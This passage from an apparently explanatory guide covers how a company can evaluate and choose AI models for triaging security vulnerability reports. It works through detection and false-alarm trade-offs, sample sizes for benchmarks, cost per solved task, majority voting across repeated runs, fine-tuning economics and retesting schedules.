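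The team should keep every raw answer, including those its software can't read. Berriche and colleagues found that one benchmark's scoring program could read only 2 of a model's 1,000 answers. Both were right, and the program excluded the rest, so the model scored 100%.

Suppose two candidates produce these results on the 400 reports:

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws passed to an engineer, out of 100 | 84 | 78 |
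| Real flaws dismissed | 6 | 20 |
| Real flaws refused | 10 | 2 |
| Harmless reports passed to an engineer, out of 300 | 90 | 45 |
| Harmless reports dismissed | 198 | 252 |
| Harmless reports refused | 12 | 3 |

If engineers read every report that a model refuses, they see 94 of the 100 real flaws with model A and only 80 with model B, even though B gives more correct verdicts (330, compared with 282 for A). With A, they have to read 196 reports instead of 128. That is about five extra reports for each extra real flaw, which most security teams would probably accept.

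*Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of agents that filter scanner alerts, counts dismissals of real flaws separately, as safety violations. The company should do the same, because a false alarm takes some of an engineer's time, but a dismissed flaw may stay in the product until an attacker finds it.

The private set also probably contains a larger share of real flaws than the company's inbox. The team should measure detection and false alarm rates on this set, then use those rates and the share of real flaws in its inbox to estimate how many alerts to expect.

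### How many cases are enough

The standard error shows how much a score would typically vary if the team had drawn a different set of cases. For n pass-or-fail tasks and a success rate p:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 41 tasks, the number of flaws in ExploitBench, and a success rate of 32%, the standard error is about 7 points. A 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, from 18% to 46%. (ExploitBench gives partial credit, so this isn't its exact margin of error.)

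Comparing two models takes many more tasks. To find a real difference 80% of the time, while declaring a difference between equal models only 5% of the time, each model needs:

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates, and 7.85 comes from the 80% and 5% requirements. Telling 40% from 50% takes about 385 tasks per model, and telling 40% from 60% takes about 95. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed.

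Those figures assume that each model gets its own random tasks, so one may do better just because its tasks were easier. Giving both models the same tasks removes that source of luck. Tasks that both solve or both fail don't affect the difference between their scores, so only the share on which exactly one succeeds, d, adds to the noise:

n = 7.85 × (d − (p₁ − p₂)²) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Two unrelated models with success rates of 40% and 50% would disagree on half the tasks, so the team would again need 385 tasks to tell them apart. If the models disagree on a quarter of the tasks, 189 are enough. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that real models agree often enough to roughly halve the noise on typical benchmarks. With the noise halved, the team would need about 190 shared tasks to tell 40% from 50%, and about 50 to tell 40% from 60%.

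Running each task several times helps too, because a model can pass a task once and fail it the next time. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks, and the highest and lowest scores for a single set-up were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. In an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the smallest gap between two models that a set of 198 questions can detect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 points with ten.

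Repeated runs don't replace varied cases, though, and ten reports of the same flaw provide little more information than one. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error up to three times as large on a reading test. The team should keep one report per flaw or treat the duplicates as a group.

The usual standard error formulas are also unreliable for small test sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against using them with fewer than a few hundred items. If a model fails all 41 tasks in a set, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although the model's true success rate could be as high as about 7%.

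The company has only 100 real flaws to test with, so it can see large differences between the models' detection rates but not small ones. If two models are too close to tell apart, the team can choose between them on price.

### Cost per solved task

AISI compared the cost of open-weight and closed models on security tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
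|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 |

The open-weight models were 2.5 and 45 times cheaper. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

Because every attempt succeeded, the cost of an attempt was also the cost of a success. On harder tasks, a buyer also pays for the failures:

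cost per solved task = cost per attempt / success rate

If the cost per attempt stayed the same, GLM-5.2 would be cheaper per success than Opus 4.6 as long as it succeeded at least 40% as often. To be cheaper than Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro would need to succeed only 2.2% as often.

On hard tasks, a much cheaper model can still cost more per solved task. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) found that open-weight models cost the least per attempt on long security tasks but the most per success, because they solved fewer than 4% of the tasks. GLM-5, an older model than GLM-5.2, cost more than $450 for each V8 task it solved. Across the benchmark, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex tool cost $19.23 per solved task, while Claude Code cost $71.58.

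A cheap model can make up for a low success rate through repeated attempts if a program can recognise a correct answer. With a chance p of success each time, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 10% chance of solving a task and each attempt cost $0.28, 22 attempts would give it a 90% chance of solving the task at least once for $6.16, about half the price of one attempt by Opus 4.5. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that many attempts by a weaker model can be better value than a few by a stronger one.

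An agent's repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt. If it had the same chance on every task, it would have solved 88% at least once in five attempts, but it solved 52.9%, because it nearly always failed on some tasks and nearly always succeeded on others.

Repetition also fails when the checker makes mistakes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied code that passed its tests but had hidden bugs. When accepting a faulty program did four times as much harm as accepting a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown. Further attempts were too likely to produce faulty programs that passed the tests.

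Triage has this problem because a program can confirm that a report's input crashes the software, but no simple check can prove that a report is harmless. The team could instead run a cheap model five times and combine its verdicts. Suppose each run flags 70% of real flaws and 20% of harmless reports, and errors are independent across runs.

| Reports flagged | One run | Any of five runs | At least three of five |
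|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaws | 70% | 99.8% | 84% |
| Harmless reports | 20% | 67% | 6% |

Acting on an alarm from any run catches nearly every flaw but overwhelms the engineers with false alarms, while a majority vote catches more flaws and raises fewer false alarms than a single run. The gains would be smaller in practice because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and voting can't correct a misreading that occurs in every run.

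Evidence on how well small models find flaws in code is mixed. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), one run of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, reported 72% to 78% of the findings of each stronger model, and ten runs combined reported 97% to 99%. However, the study covered only one program and did not test whether the findings were real, so the ten runs may also have produced many false alarms.

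In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), DeepSeek's model had the lowest cost per unique bug, at $11, compared with about $37 for OpenAI's Sol. But DeepSeek's model found only 19 bugs, while Sol found 116. A company that wants a few bugs cheaply should choose DeepSeek's model, and one that needs to find as many as possible should choose Sol.

Sol's smaller relative Luna found only 4 bugs in that study. But *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), which counted how many known flaws each system reported, found that GPT-5.6 Luna reported 11 more than GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol cost 35 times as much. Claude Opus 5 reported 12 more than Claude Sonnet 5 and cost 4.2 times as much. Neither a model's price nor its rank on one security task reliably predicts how it will rank on another.

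For triage, engineers' time may cost more than the model. Suppose one model costs $1 more per report than another but sends engineers 10 fewer of every 100 harmless reports, and an engineer paid $100 an hour takes half an hour to reject each one. For every 100 harmless reports, the company pays $100 more for the model and saves $500 of engineers' time.

### When to fine-tune a small model

Small specialized models suit narrow, repetitive jobs, so fine-tuning is better suited to assigning severity ratings than to deciding whether a flaw is real, which may require exploring a large codebase. Fine-tuning is also attractive if reports must stay within the company and it can run only small models.

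Feng and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on about 4,000 reports. The best one got 56.3% of severity bands right, compared with 43.8% before fine-tuning with its best prompt and 49.6% for the best larger model. Its accuracy on new reports is probably lower, because they chose its settings using the test reports, and even at 56.3% it gets more than four in ten wrong. The larger models were also old, so a current general model might do better without fine-tuning.

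The company's 500 reports are few for this kind of training, and it needs most of them for testing. If preparing the data and training the model cost $20,000 and save $0.50 per report, the company needs 40,000 reports to break even. Since it handles only hundreds a year, it should use a general model with good instructions.

### How often to repeat the test

The team should repeat a small version of the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the harness. A provider can also update or withdraw a commercial model, whereas a company that hosts an open-weight model decides when to change it. Recording the exact model version and the date of each run makes changes in results easier to trace.

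A full comparison about twice a year seems reasonable at the current pace of progress. AISI found that open-weight models caught up with closed ones on security tasks after four to seven months, so a much cheaper option may appear within that time. A new model that does clearly better on the public test most similar to the task is a good reason to run the comparison early.

The team should run each new test on both the current model and its possible replacements, since Irregular doesn't treat results from different months as comparable. The team should also add recent reports to its test set and remove any it has published.
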